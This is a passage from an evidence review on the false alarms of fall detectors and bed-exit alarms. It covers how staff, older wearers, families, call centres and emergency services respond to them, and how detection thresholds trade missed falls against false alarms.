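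Learned disbelief is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the share of alarms that are real. Many fall detectors have as low a share as the hospital monitors did, and it is often below the 10% at which Manzey and colleagues saw people ignore most alarms they could not check. Checking a fall alarm usually means walking to the room, which takes longer than eight or 14 seconds. The possibility of a long lie is a reason to go anyway, but urgency made only a modest difference to the students Bliss tested.

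In the more directly relevant bed-exit trial by Balaguera and colleagues, about 62% of the alerts that the team checked were real, and nurses reset alerts after 46 seconds on average. That fits the laboratory finding that people answer alarms when most are real. But the trial had no comparison group with a less accurate alarm, and the average excludes the 229 alerts with late or missing resets. In contrast, staff in Lancashire complained of alarm fatigue from radar sensors, but the evidence is their reports rather than measured response times.

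The research least resembles the situation of relatives who receive alarms from an older person's home. If the person falls once every three years and the detector catches 80% of falls but gives one false alarm a month, the family would receive about 45 false alarms for each real one, over almost four years. The students in Berlin made 100 decisions in about 13 minutes, so their behaviour can't show whether disbelief builds up or fades when alarms come a month apart.

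## How do staff in hospitals and care homes respond to fall alarms?

Staff often take minutes to answer an alarm. They seem to come sooner when the alarm goes directly to the person responsible and false alarms are rare. Researchers have measured response times mainly for call bells and bed-exit alarms, and hardly ever for fall detectors. Bed-exit alarms are meant to bring help before a fall, but in randomised hospital trials patients fell about as often with them as without them.

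### Answering calls in nursing homes

Staff have to respond to fall alarms alongside their other work, including ordinary requests for help. Ali and Li (2020), in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, studied how staff handled those requests in four homes in upstate New York. They observed all four homes for 150 hours, then spent about 90 hours in one of them, a 300-bed public home, timing responses to 201 call lights. A call light goes on when a resident asks for help, so staff had little reason to doubt that the request was real.

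The homes expected staff to respond within five minutes, but staff took longer for half of the timed calls. In 20 of the 201 calls, staff switched off the light without helping the resident at once because they were too busy. In more than 3% of calls, they forgot to come back. In more than 8%, the resident waited a long time and then had to tell staff about the call in person.

Ali and Li chose this home partly because residents and families had complained about long waits, and they collected their data around mealtimes, when calls were most frequent. Staff in an average home at a quieter hour probably respond faster.

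False alarms can't explain these delays. Nursing assistants could not leave one resident in the middle of care to help another, and some tasks, such as using a lifting machine, needed two people. They had no system for contacting each other, so many ran across the unit to find a free colleague. Licensed practical nurses, whose main job is to give medication and take vital signs, often walked past residents who had called, although the homes required everyone on the unit to answer. Staff also could not tell from the call lights which requests were urgent.

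How much work a fall detector would add to such a home depends on its false alarm rate. Ali and Li recorded just over two call lights an hour, though they may have missed some. In the 50-resident home described earlier, a detector with one false alarm per resident a month would add fewer than two alarms a day. A detector with 0.049 false alarms per resident an hour would add about two and a half alarms an hour, roughly as many as the recorded call lights.

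Response times can also be misleading. If a researcher had measured only how quickly staff switched off the light, the 20 cancelled calls would have looked like prompt responses, although the residents were still waiting.

### Sending alerts to the nurse responsible

*Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2022) compared two alarm systems on four wards of a Taiwanese hospital. Three wards used a mat that raised an alert only when the patient had left it. The alert looked the same as any other call on the monitors in the corridor and at the nursing station, and staff could switch it off from the station.

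The fourth ward had introduced a smart system in 2017. Its motion-sensing mattress distinguished between a patient in bed, at the edge of the bed and out of bed, so nurses could get an alert as soon as the patient began to sit up. The monitors showed the reason for each alarm, and the system also sent it to the assigned nurse's mobile phone. The nurse could speak to the patient through a speaker near the bed and stop a bed-exit alert at the bedside.

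A research nurse timed 230 alarms from the first ring until somebody dealt with them. Wen and colleagues also asked 82 nurses which alarms they found most annoying, cumbersome, time-consuming and easy to ignore.

| | Three traditional wards | Smart ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms observed | 120 | 110 |
| False bed-exit alarms | 42 | 0 |
| Average time until somebody dealt with an alarm | 146 seconds | 59 seconds |
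| Nurses who found the bed-exit alert easiest to ignore | 56% | 32% |
| Nurses who found no alarm easy to ignore | 14% | 48% |
| Nurses who found the bed-exit alert most cumbersome | 21% | 44% |

The alarm counts and times record what happened on the wards, while the last three rows record opinions.

Phone alerts can explain only part of the difference in response times. Nurses on the smart ward dealt with 34 of the 110 alarms because of a phone message. Even if they had handled those 34 instantly and taken the traditional wards' average of 146 seconds for the rest, the overall average would have been about 101 seconds. The actual average was 59 seconds, so they were probably also quicker with the other alarms. Knowing the reason for each alarm may have helped, and so may the lack of false alarms. But Wen and colleagues did not assign the systems at random, and the wards may have differed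 in staffing or layout. They advise caution about the cause.

The two averages may also measure different things. On the traditional wards, a nurse could end a bed-exit alert from the station without seeing the patient, and on the smart ward a nurse could resolve a call by phone. Both averages include call buttons as well as bed-exit alerts. The averages therefore don't show how long a patient who was getting up waited for someone to arrive.

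The count of false alarms is more convincing. The traditional wards had 42 false bed-exit alerts, which made up 35% of all alarms, including call buttons, so an even larger share of the bed-exit alerts must have been false. The smart ward had no false alarms among 110, so its true false alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Some of the improvement may come from how false alarms were defined, because an alert that a patient is sitting up is correct even if the patient then lies down again.

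Nurses on the smart ward were twice as likely to name the bed-exit alert as the most cumbersome alarm. Wen and colleagues suggest that the system had drawn nurses' attention to these alerts and led them to act. Nurses who go to the bedside every time may well find the alert more burdensome than nurses who ignore it. Only 7 of the 25 nurses on the smart ward agreed that the system had reduced the stress of caring for patients, and 15 were neutral.

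In the Massachusetts trial by Balaguera and colleagues, nurses reset bed-exit alerts after 46 seconds on average. The system also sent alerts to the phones of the patient's nurse and aide. The 91 patients set off 1,645 alerts in 234 patient-days, or about seven per patient per day. In a sample that the team checked, 62% of alerts were real. If that share held for all the alerts, there were nearly three false alerts per patient per day.

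Nurses took about 14 seconds longer to respond overnight than during the day. After the team adjusted for other differences, nurses responded about as quickly to patients in distant rooms as to those near the nursing station. Balaguera and colleagues suggest that phone alerts may make distance less important. However, every patient in the trial also had the hospital's existing bed alarm, which sounded aloud and flashed a light in the corridor, so some nurses may have been responding to that alarm. Some of the authors worked for the company that makes the new system.

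The best measurement of responses to actual falls comes from the English care homes with ceiling lamps, where staff reached residents about eight minutes sooner on average once the lamps began sending alerts. This compares alerts with no alerts, so it doesn't show whether staff would still come as quickly after a year of false alarms.

### What staff think of the alarms

Some studies have asked staff for their views without timing their responses. About one in a hundred alarms from HELPER, the ceiling-mounted detector piloted in a Canadian psychiatric hospital, was real. Coahran and colleagues interviewed nurses after the pilot. Interviews can't establish whether the nurses responded more slowly as false alarms accumulated, because that would have required timing their responses throughout the pilot.

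The Massachusetts team held two focus groups with 25 nurses in total. The nurses liked being able to see on their phones which patient was moving. Some alerts went off when a patient got back into bed or rolled towards the edge, but the nurses described these as a minor inconvenience. They could end a false alert by tapping a box at the bedside, and most of their alerts were real, so nurses with a less accurate system might be less tolerant.

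Mileski, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, reviewed 28 articles about bed, chair and other alarms in long-term care. They grouped the articles' statements about what made alarms work well or badly into themes. Of the 61 mentions of barriers, 23 were that alarms are ineffective on their own, 12 were about alarm fatigue among caregivers, and eight were about the difficulty of using alarms properly. One complaint was that an alarm may sound only after the resident has left the chair or already fallen.

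The same review counted 57 mentions of things that made alarms work better, most often careful implementation and improvements in technology. These counts show how often writers raised a subject, not what proportion of nurses have alarm fatigue or whether it is a bigger problem than cost. Mileski and colleagues also did not account for bias in the articles, so an untested opinion could count as much as a measured result.

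Staff can like a fall detection system and still tire of its alarms. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that at least 80% to 90% of patients, caregivers and health workers were generally satisfied with the systems they tried, but that frequent false alarms and technical problems, such as flat batteries and disconnected sensors, led to alarm fatigue and less use. Of the 33 studies in the review, 18 ran for less than a year, which leaves little time to find out whether satisfaction lasts.

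None of these studies used either of the alarm-fatigue questionnaires developed for hospital staff. Wen and colleagues wrote their own questions because they found no suitable questionnaire about using such a system. No published study appears to have given an alarm-fatigue questionnaire to staff who receive alerts from an AI fall detector. Claims that these detectors cause or relieve alarm fatigue therefore rest on interviews, complaints and general satisfaction surveys.

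### Do alarms reduce falls?

Bed-exit alarms are meant to prevent falls, whereas fall detectors can at best shorten the time a person spends on the floor. Researchers have run randomised trials to test whether bed-exit alarms do prevent falls.

*Systematic review and Meta-analysis of Mobilization Alarms to Prevent Falls in Hospitals* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues) combined 11 randomised trials and 45 non-randomised studies of mobilisation alarms, which include bed-exit alarms and similar devices for chairs. The table gives the combined results of the randomised trials. A ratio of 1 means that alarms made no difference.

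| Outcome | Comparisons | Patients with alarms compared with those without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of falls | 13 | 0.93 times | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Rate of falls with injury | 7 | 1.00 times | 0.87 to 1.16 |
| Falls per 1,000 occupied bed-days | 9 | 0.20 fewer | 1.03 fewer to 0.64 more |
| Odds of falling at least once | 5 | 1.11 times | 0.91 to 1.35 |

For a ward with 30 occupied beds, the third row means about two fewer falls a year, with a plausible range from 11 fewer to seven more. A modest benefit is still possible, but the trials make a large one unlikely.

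Alarms can change how many falls staff count. If an alarm brings a nurse to a patient who has fallen and would otherwise have got up unseen, the nurse reports a fall that would have been missed. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* gives this explanation for the studies in which recorded falls rose after staff introduced a monitoring system. Injuries should be a fairer test because they are harder to overlook, and they did not differ in the combined trials.

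The results of individual trials are uncertain. A cluster trial led by Ron Shorr, who later worked on the meta-analysis, randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. Published in 2012, it tested a programme to increase the use of bed alarms in hospital and found no significant effect on falls or injuries. In a British trial by Sahota and colleagues (2014) of 1,839 patients on acute general wards, the rate of falls with injury was 1.6 times as high among patients with pressure sensors as among those without. The confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 3.08, so this is weak evidence that the sensors did harm, but it gives no sign that they helped.

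*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* concludes, partly from the British trial, that detection systems have not consistently reduced falls or injuries. It also covers an Australian study by Pham and colleagues (2022) that tested wearable movement sensors on hospital patients over five years. Falls with injury were 44% less common with the sensors, but the confidence interval was again very wide, from 83% fewer to 79% more.

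In that review, only Holmes and colleagues (2007) found a significant reduction in falls, an average of 1.6 fewer a month among American dementia-unit residents. Their study was small and not randomised, and it found no significant difference in injuries.

Much of what the review calls "fall detection" consists of bed-exit alarms and other systems that warn of risky movement, so the review's disappointing results on falls are a poor test of fall detectors. It compares falls, injuries, accuracy and user satisfaction, but not time spent on the floor, which a detector could most plausibly reduce.

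Bed-exit alarms may fail partly because help arrives too late. On the three traditional wards in Taiwan, the mat raised an alert after the patient had left it, and nurses took almost two and a half minutes on average to deal with an alarm. A patient who is unsteady on standing could fall in the first few seconds. An alarm that sounds when the patient sits up gives staff more time, but it also gives them more alerts that need no action, because patients often sit up without leaving the bed.

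Haines and colleagues note that non-randomised studies tend to report more favourable results for alarms, and suspect that these results have encouraged hospitals to use alarms widely. Hospitals often buy a new system after a period with many falls, and falls may then decrease even if the system has no effect. The Taiwanese department, for example, bought its smart system because falls were increasing and the old alarms were often false.

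Small studies can also make a system look effective by chance. None of the 91 patients in the trial by Balaguera and colleagues fell from bed. The ward's previous rate was 2.4 falls per 1,000 patient-days, so one would expect about 0.6 falls in the trial's 234 patient-days. Even if the system had no effect, the chance of seeing no falls was better than even.

### Taking alarms away

If alarms do little to prevent falls, staff might be better off without them. Brusco, Hutchinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mobilisation alarm triggers, response times and utilisation*, estimate that mobilisation alarms cost A$58 million a year in Australia. Haines and colleagues estimate that the alarms take up 11% of hospitals' fall-prevention resources, and call them low-value care.

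In a Melbourne trial, hospital wards reduced or eliminated their pressure-sensor alarms for set periods, and the main outcome was the rate of falls (Pu, 2025). The trial covered the 18 wards described in an earlier section, all of which used alarms heavily. Wards changed at randomly chosen times, so the researchers could compare those that had changed with those that had not.

The title of the team's conference presentation, *Bed alarms for the prevention of falls in hospitals* (2024), describes the study as a "noninferiority trial". In this design, researchers decide beforehand how large an increase in falls they would accept, then test whether the increase stays below that limit when alarms are removed. This suits the question better than an ordinary trial because a hospital that removes alarms mainly needs to know that it isn't putting patients in danger.

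Haines, Pu and colleagues write that, according to recent trials, alarms may be low-value care. The Melbourne trial is presumably one of these, but their abstract doesn't give its fall rates. The combined results of the randomised trials suggest that patients with alarms fall between 0.83 and 1.04 times as often as those without, so removing alarms elsewhere could plausibly lower the fall rate by up to 4% or raise it by up to 20%.

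Some nursing homes in the United States have removed their alarms. *Eliminating Alarms Can Help Reduce Falls* (2016) describes a facility run by Oakwood Lutheran Senior Ministries in Madison, Wisconsin, that set out in April 2016 to stop using alarms by July. Lauren Hartlaub, Oakwood's director of quality assurance and risk management, said staff tuned alarms out because they heard so many, and families sometimes switched them off. Without alarms, she said, staff had to visit residents more often and anticipate what they needed. She also thought residents slept better, because alarms had chirped when batteries were low or mats were badly positioned.

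Falls at the facility went from four in January to three in June, which is no evidence of an effect in either direction. The facility had not relied heavily on alarms before, and most of its residents were there for rehabilitation. It phased out floor mats and low beds at the same time because Hartlaub considered them a hazard for people who got up on their own. The facility abandoned alarms without an obvious rise in falls, but the same might not happen on a dementia unit.

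A second argument for removal is that alarms discourage people from moving. In the same article, Marcus Escobedo of the John A. Hartford Foundation, which funds work on the care of older people, compared alarms to restraints. A person who learns that an alarm sounds whenever they stand up may stay seated, lose strength and become more likely to fall.

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates fall-prevention alarms in nursing homes as it does physical restraints, according to UC Davis. In hospitals, however, financial incentives encourage alarm use. CMS no longer reimburses hospitals for the extra cost of treating injuries from falls on their wards, so they have a strong reason to be seen trying to prevent falls. According to UC Davis, more than a third of hospital patients have fall-prevention alarms, despite strong evidence that the alarms are ineffective.

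The comparison with restraints applies less to fall detectors, which should stay silent when a person stands up and walks around. But a detector that often raises false alarms when its wearer sits down heavily could still make them reluctant to move.

Getting staff to stop using alarms takes effort. American researchers have designed a trial on 30 hospital wards to compare intensive and lighter coaching for staff who are giving up alarms. Support can also include training, feedback on alarm use, and a technician who helps patients move safely. The need for such support suggests that nurses often see alarms as protecting patients, and perhaps themselves if a patient falls.

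### Keeping alarms but using them better

Some clinicians would keep alarms for selected patients. Elizabeth Landsverk, a geriatrician quoted in *Eliminating Alarms Can Help Reduce Falls*, supported using them judiciously, although she had seen patients unclip an alarm and carry it in a shirt pocket without setting it off. Mileski and colleagues also argue that alarms can be an important protection for fall-prone residents, provided that homes choose those residents carefully, train staff and send each alert to a specific caregiver.

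The case for better routing is reasonable but incomplete. The Taiwanese comparison suggests that accurate alerts sent to the right nurse are associated with quicker responses and fewer nurses who find bed-exit alerts easy to ignore. Neither that study nor the one in Massachusetts was designed to test whether patients fell less often as a result. Better routing also depends on someone being free to respond. In the New York homes, a message to an assistant's phone would have saved her from running across the unit to find a colleague, but she would still have had to finish lifting one resident before helping another.

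A hospital that removes its alarms could put the money and time into measures with better evidence. Cochrane's *How effective are interventions designed to reduce falls in older people* in hospitals, published in 2026, covers 55 studies with 104,474 participants. It concludes that tailored education for staff, patients and families probably reduces falls, and that changes in how acute hospitals deliver care probably do too. An earlier meta-analysis, *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals*, found that education reduced the rate of falls by 30%, while bed alarms, chair alarms and wearable sensors had no significant effect. Education is of limited use to patients who can't remember the advice. Staff may also feel least able to do without alarms for people with cognitive impairment, and Cochrane calls for more research on this group.

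### AI alerts in hospitals in 2026

Hospitals are introducing AI systems that recognise when a patient is about to get up. *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (Health Data Management, 2026) describes one at Emory Healthcare. The system, from VirtuSense, uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. When the sensor detects movements that often precede getting out of bed, the device tells the patient that help is on the way and alerts staff. This makes it closer to a bed-exit alarm than to a fall detector.

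Emory first evaluated the system in a single unit, where total falls and falls with injury both decreased, and then extended it to five more hospitals. The evaluation was a quality-improvement project, and its design does not separate the effect of the sensor from the effect of how staff organised their work around it. Haines and colleagues found that similar before-and-after results from single units had overstated the benefits of older alarms.

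Deepak Gaddipati, the founder of VirtuSense, estimated that the system can detect signs that some patients are about to get up 30 to 60 seconds before they do. In the Massachusetts trial, nurses took 46 seconds on average to reset an alert, and longer at night, so a nurse might still arrive just as the patient stood up or slightly after. The spoken message may give staff a little more time if the patient understands it and waits.

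Health Data Management recommends that hospitals track how staff respond as well as how often patients fall, but its article doesn't report Emory's response times, how many alerts were false, or how many each nurse received. A hospital considering the same system would need those numbers to estimate how often its nurses would leave one patient to check on another who had not tried to get up.

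## What do false alarms do to older people, their families and emergency services?

False alarms embarrass people who wear fall detectors, so some leave the device at home or stop using it. Discomfort, charging and stigma also discourage people from wearing detectors, and the one trial that followed wearers closely was too small to separate these causes. Relatives and call centres deal with many alarms that need no action, but hardly anyone has counted how many false calls fall detectors make to emergency lines.

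### Four months with a pendant

Chaudhuri (2015), in *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device*, followed 18 people aged 71 to 99 in the Puget Sound area of Washington State. All had fallen before, and 12 lived alone. Each received a device to wear on a lanyard or belt clip for up to four months. If it detected a fall, it opened a two-way call with the front desk of the wearer's housing community. Chaudhuri checked the device's log every day and asked participants about each alarm.

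The device raised 84 fall alarms, of which 83 were false, or about one per wearer every 13 days. Thirty-five of the false alarms happened during ordinary activity, such as sitting down at the dinner table. Another 23 happened when the device fell or its owner put it down. Nine came from misuse, such as waving the device about to show it to relatives, and participants could not explain the other 16.

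The only real alarm came from a woman who fell backwards at a theatre and hit her head. The device called the front desk, but she was unconscious, and its GPS wrongly showed her location as a large body of water.

The participants reported 12 falls. The device detected one and missed three, hence the 25% sensitivity mentioned earlier. The other eight happened when the person wasn't wearing the device, four of them while it was on its charger.

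### Why ten people left

Ten of the 18 did not finish the trial. One woman's family withdrew her after a fall, and the other nine chose to leave. Chaudhuri names false alarms as a common reason. One woman gave up the device after it went off while she was out to dinner with her daughter. Another complained that it went off in the middle of the night and that she could not control it. Others found it too big or heavy, or saw no benefit in it. One participant with numb hands had trouble fitting the device into the charger, and another left after her daughter died. Chaudhuri does not say how many people gave each reason.

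| | Eight who finished | Ten who left early |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 83 | 89 |
| Average time in the trial | 123 days | 47 days |
| False alarms per person | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Average gap between false alarms | 14 days | 11 days |

People who left had false alarms slightly more often than those who finished, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Those who finished had nearly three times as many false alarms each because they stayed longer. How much a false alarm matters may therefore depend on where it happens and who hears it, and some people may mind less than others.

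Chaudhuri also compared use of the device in the five days before and after a false alarm and found no significant change (p = 0.67). That test could easily have missed an effect, because the device counted as used on any day it spent at least 20 minutes off its charger. Many participants took it off for public meetings or church because they did not want it to go off there, but those days could still have counted as days of use.

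Use also declined after about two months among those who finished the study. Chaudhuri suggests that people grew tired of the device or began to forget it.

### What would remain without false alarms

Correct alerts also caused embarrassment. The device announced aloud when its battery was low, often in the afternoon after a full night's charging. One participant heard this in a meeting and quickly pulled the device out, and it then reported a fall. She tried to cancel the alarm, but the front desk had already answered. Another described looking round at other people as if the noise had come from one of them.

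Better fall detection would not stop the battery warning, make the device lighter or protect people while it charges. *Exploring factors affecting the acceptance of fall detection technology among older adults*, a study based on interviews with older people and their families, found that people also worried about dizziness, skin irritation and radiation from worn detectors.

Stigma would also remain. Chaudhuri held five focus groups with 27 older people, and one said it was hard to accept a walker or similar aid because it meant "you're an old poop". Many people in the trial did not think they needed a detector. One man who fell at least four times during it said he did not consider himself "a faller".

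False alarms seem to be the main reason participants felt they had lost control of the device. Few reported cancelling a call, and most forgot how. One complained that the front desk answered before there was time to cancel, though such a quick response would help after a real fall.

### Reassurance and the fear of bothering others

Older people often want a detector because it can call for help automatically. For *It Is Always on Your Mind*, Williams, Victor and McCrindle (2013) showed a mock-up of a wrist-worn device to nine focus groups in south-east England, totalling 47 older people and carers. Participants welcomed the automatic call. One person with Parkinson's disease explained that people with the condition often freeze after a fall and would not be able to press a button. For carers, the main benefit was reassurance. But participants saw only a mock-up, so they had not experienced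 the mistakes a working device would make.

An automatic call also takes the decision to seek help away from the wearer. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people avoided wearing detectors because of discomfort or false alarms. Others disliked having no control over alerts because they did not want to "bother" anyone. Other researchers they cite suggested that some older people might refuse a detector for fear that reports of their falls would lead to a move into care. A more accurate detector could make that fear worse, because it would report more of their falls.

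A review of interview studies, *Perspectives of older people about contingency planning for falls in the community*, found similar worries about ordinary alarm pendants. People feared being startled by an accidental call and becoming a burden to others, and one person said the alarm seemed to have "a mind of its own".

Some wearers take false alarms as evidence that the system works. One man in Chaudhuri's trial was pleased when the researcher called about his alarms, because it showed that somebody had received them. A false alarm does show that the battery and connection are working and that someone is at the other end, but it doesn't show that the device would recognise a real fall. The device in this trial missed three of the four falls that happened while it was worn. The man was also reassured partly because the researcher took an interest in every alarm, which a commercial service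 may not do.

People may also tolerate false alarms better when they are rarer. *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Berlin in which 181 people received a necklace that could detect falls, a base station, motion sensors and access to a social service for a year. They had about four automatic accidental alarms each, compared with one every 13 days in Chaudhuri's trial. Only 16 dropped out, some because they died or moved. But people could stay in the study without wearing the necklace, so the low dropout rate doesn't show that they wore it.

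The Berlin system did not clearly make people feel safer. Their average concern about falling rose from 1.6 to 1.8 on a four-point scale, a change too small to matter clinically. The increase can't be attributed to the alarms, because the control group did not answer the survey and the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Surveys of users are more positive. The review *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation* cites an American survey in which 92.7% of users were satisfied with their personal alarms. It also cites a British alarm service where 40% of calls in 1987 were false. These were largely button alarms, and the satisfaction figure would exclude people who had given theirs up.

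Evidence from another kind of alert suggests that false alarms can make people feel less well. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* followed 80 people for two weeks, and ten of them received false warnings of an irregular heartbeat. These warnings were associated with lower perceived physical well-being and less confidence in managing symptoms. False fall alarms probably worry wearers less, because wearers usually know whether they have fallen, though their relatives do not.

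### What happens to relatives

A daughter who gets a fall alert at work has to find out whether it is real. If her mother doesn't answer the phone, it may be because she is on the floor or because she left the phone in another room. The daughter can drive over, ask a neighbour to check or call an ambulance. If an alert comes at night, she may have to decide half asleep.

*Indoor and Outdoor Social Alarms* (Sjölinder and Avatare Nöu, 2014) found that relatives in Sweden were reluctant to take alarm calls. They wanted to be there for the older person but felt the decisions were too difficult and the responsibility too great. They preferred an alarm centre to answer first and notify them afterwards. In *Colombian Stakeholder Perceptions and Recommendations Regarding Fall Detection Systems for Older Adults*, most carers and older people wanted only a text message or an email. That would be less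 intrusive, but a relative who is asleep could easily miss it.

*Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values* (Berridge, Chan and Choi, 2019) gives the fullest account of how false alerts affect families. It draws on interviews with 41 residents, relatives and staff in six American apartment buildings for older people on low incomes. The buildings offered motion sensors that raised an alert when a resident was inactive for too long. These sensors do not detect falls, but their alerts were handled in a similar way to fall alarms. An operator called the resident, then the family, and sometimes sent an emergency crew.

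Residents born in China and Korea gave up the system more often than the others, partly because its frequent false alerts interrupted their children at work or made them drive a long way to check on their parents. Social workers said the residents, not their children, complained about this. Some residents begged to be released from the service. Everyone who had an emergency crew respond to a false alarm found it intensely embarrassing. One Korean-speaking woman was out when a crew broke down her door, and the building's superintendent told her to pay for it. She was still upset two years later.

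Much of this evidence comes from social workers, and only 11 of the people interviewed were relatives or other emergency contacts. Still, it suggests that a family can lose a detector because of false alarms even if the relatives would have tolerated the alarms.

Relatives also worry that no alarm will come when help is needed. In *Beyond Adoption*, a British study of pendant alarms, people sometimes set off the alarm without needing help, but more often they did not use it when their carers thought they should have.

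Some relatives presumably mute fall alerts after repeated false alarms. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens, how quickly relatives respond to alerts, or whether they respond more slowly as false alarms accumulate. To answer these questions, a study would need to record each alert, what the relative did, and whether the person had fallen.

### What call centres receive

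Call centres keep better records. The table compares the Berlin system with a Czech monitoring centre that Janovský, Maška and Hána (2024) studied for two years in *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*. The centre's clients carried a GPS tracker with an emergency button and fall detection.

| | Berlin | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 181 | 216 |
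| Alarms of all kinds | 1,897 in one year | 4,409 in two years |
| Alarms per user per year | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| Accidental | 50% | 55% |
| Raised automatically | 49% | 7% |
| Needed help | 1% | 17% |

The figures in the last row are not directly comparable, because Zoellick and colleagues counted only the 22 emergencies in which somebody went to hospital or needed other assistance, while the Czech figure includes every alarm that required the centre to intervene. In both services, some of the remaining alarms were tests.

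Fall detection accounted for many of the accidental alarms in Berlin, where 72% were triggered automatically. In the Czech service, people had pressed a button in all but 300 cases, so better fall detection would have prevented few of the calls.

Janovský and colleagues recorded 124 falls among the alarms, 41 of them serious or potentially dangerous, but do not say how many of those 300 suspected falls were real. If the device had detected all 124 by itself, 41% of its fall alarms would have been real. The true share is probably lower, since some people who fell must have pressed the button.

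The Berlin figures also show how many unnecessary calls a call centre keeps away from emergency lines. If 10,000 people used the same system and every automatic alarm that was accidental or false went straight to the emergency number, dispatchers would get about 107 such calls a day. The same people would have about three real emergencies a day, including those reported by button.

False alarms can be costly even when a call centre handles them. In Berlin, ten of the 55 alarms classed as emergencies led to a locksmith callout, some of which the service then cancelled.

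### Emergency lines

Most figures on false alerts to emergency lines concern car crash detection. In January 2023, the emergency centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 185 false crash alerts in ten days, largely because Apple devices mistook skiing for a car accident, according to Advisory Board (2023). Dispatchers had to put other callers on hold while they checked the alerts. The centre's interim director, Trina Dummer, feared that the false alerts would desensitise her staff.

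These calls show how a busy centre can be overwhelmed, but can't be used to estimate false fall alarms, because few frail people ski. British figures for cars, in the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025), are also a poor guide. About a third of automatic calls from cars in 2024 were false, compared with about three-quarters of those made with a button. An airbag going off often triggers the automatic calls, and it is much stronger evidence of an accident than a jolt to a watch is of a fall.

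Complaints that mention fall detection usually combine it with other functions. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch emergency calls false positives slammed by UK police chiefs* reports that the UK's National Police Chiefs' Council said automatic calls from smart devices were having a "significant impact" on the number of calls to police. In the United States, Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) reports similar concern about understaffed call centres.

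Google says it tested its watch's fall detection on several hundred people for over a year to avoid flooding emergency services. The testers jumped, swam and did burpees, which should reveal false alarms during exercise but not necessarily those set off when a frail person drops into a chair.

No official or peer-reviewed source appears to report how many emergency calls come from fall detection alone, what share of them are real, or how many minutes dispatchers spend on each. Part of the difficulty is how false calls are classified, and the European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2020) called for a single system so that countries could compare their figures.

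Emergency services may not know that a new function exists. In a position paper reported by The Next Web (2019), EENA complained that companies often introduced such features without informing emergency services. Its later article *The False Call Mystery* describes how false calls rose across Europe after an Android update let people call for help by pressing the power button repeatedly. The Dutch emergency service had to work out the cause itself. An update that made fall detection more sensitive could also cause this problem in many countries at once.

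EENA does not want to abolish automatic calls. It publicised the case of an 80-year-old woman in Germany whose watch alerted the emergency services after she fell while home alone, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple and others need to consult emergency services over automatic SOS calls*.

Dispatchers have to decide what to do when nobody speaks. In Grand County, Colorado, the sheriff told operators to ignore crash-detection calls from the ski slopes if nobody was on the line, since none had been a real emergency. That rule may be sensible for skiers, but for fall alarms it would leave unconscious people without help. The only real alarm in Chaudhuri's trial was a silent call, from the woman who fell at the theatre.

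## How much do thresholds and training data help?

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed falls. Better training data can reduce both kinds of error at once. In small studies, training on the wearers' own movements or on the detector's earlier mistakes cut false alarms by half or more, but older adults who tried one such detector could still expect about one false alarm an hour.

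### Reading the curve

Researchers often show the effect of a threshold by plotting sensitivity against false alarms per hour, with one point on the curve for each threshold. At the left end, the threshold is so high that the detector hardly ever raises an alarm. As the threshold drops, the curve rises steeply at first because the most obvious falls score highest, then flattens because the remaining falls look much like ordinary movement. In the data of Palmerini and colleagues, doubling the false alarms from 2.78 to 5.56 an hour raised sensitivity only from 93.7% to 95.1%, or two more falls out of 143.

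A new threshold only moves a detector along its curve. Lifting the whole curve takes better sensors, software or training data.

Aderinola and colleagues drew such curves for five models in *costream*, the study of 20-minute recordings described earlier. The recordings contain 145 real falls by people with a sensor on the lower back. The curves use 124 of these falls, and the team kept the other 21 for a final test. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the best model, QUANT, had the 75% sensitivity and 0.35 false alarms an hour reported earlier. At a threshold of 0.07, it caught 94% of falls but raised 3.41 false alarms an hour, almost ten times as many. The models performed more alike above about three false alarms an hour than below one, so comparing them at a high rate can hide differences that matter to users.

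### Choosing a threshold by cost

To choose a point on the curve, somebody has to decide how bad a missed fall is compared with a false alarm. Call that ratio *c*. The cost rule is to choose the threshold that gives the smallest value of

false alarms + *c* × missed falls

Aderinola and colleagues tried 100 thresholds between 0 and 1 for several values of *c*, the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed fall. These are the results for QUANT.

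| *c* | Threshold | Falls caught | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule not used | 0.50 | 74.8% | 0.35 | 86.5% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 78.4% | 0.48 | 82.9% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 84.3% | 0.68 | 78.9% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 87.5% | 1.09 | 70.6% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 89.1% | 1.68 | 61.4% |

The 124 recordings last about 41 hours in total, so QUANT raised about 28 false alarms at a threshold of 0.36. It missed about 19.5 falls (both figures are averages over several versions of the model). With *c* at 2, each missed fall counts as two false alarms, and the total is 28 + 2 × 19.5 = 67. The total is 77 at a threshold of 0.50, where QUANT misses more falls, and 76 at 0.28, where it raises more false alarms.

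Even with *c* at 10, the rule gives a threshold of 0.19, well above the 0.07 that catches 94% of falls. Lowering it to 0.07 would catch about six more falls but add about 72 false alarms, or 12 for each extra fall, so it would be worthwhile only if *c* were above 12.

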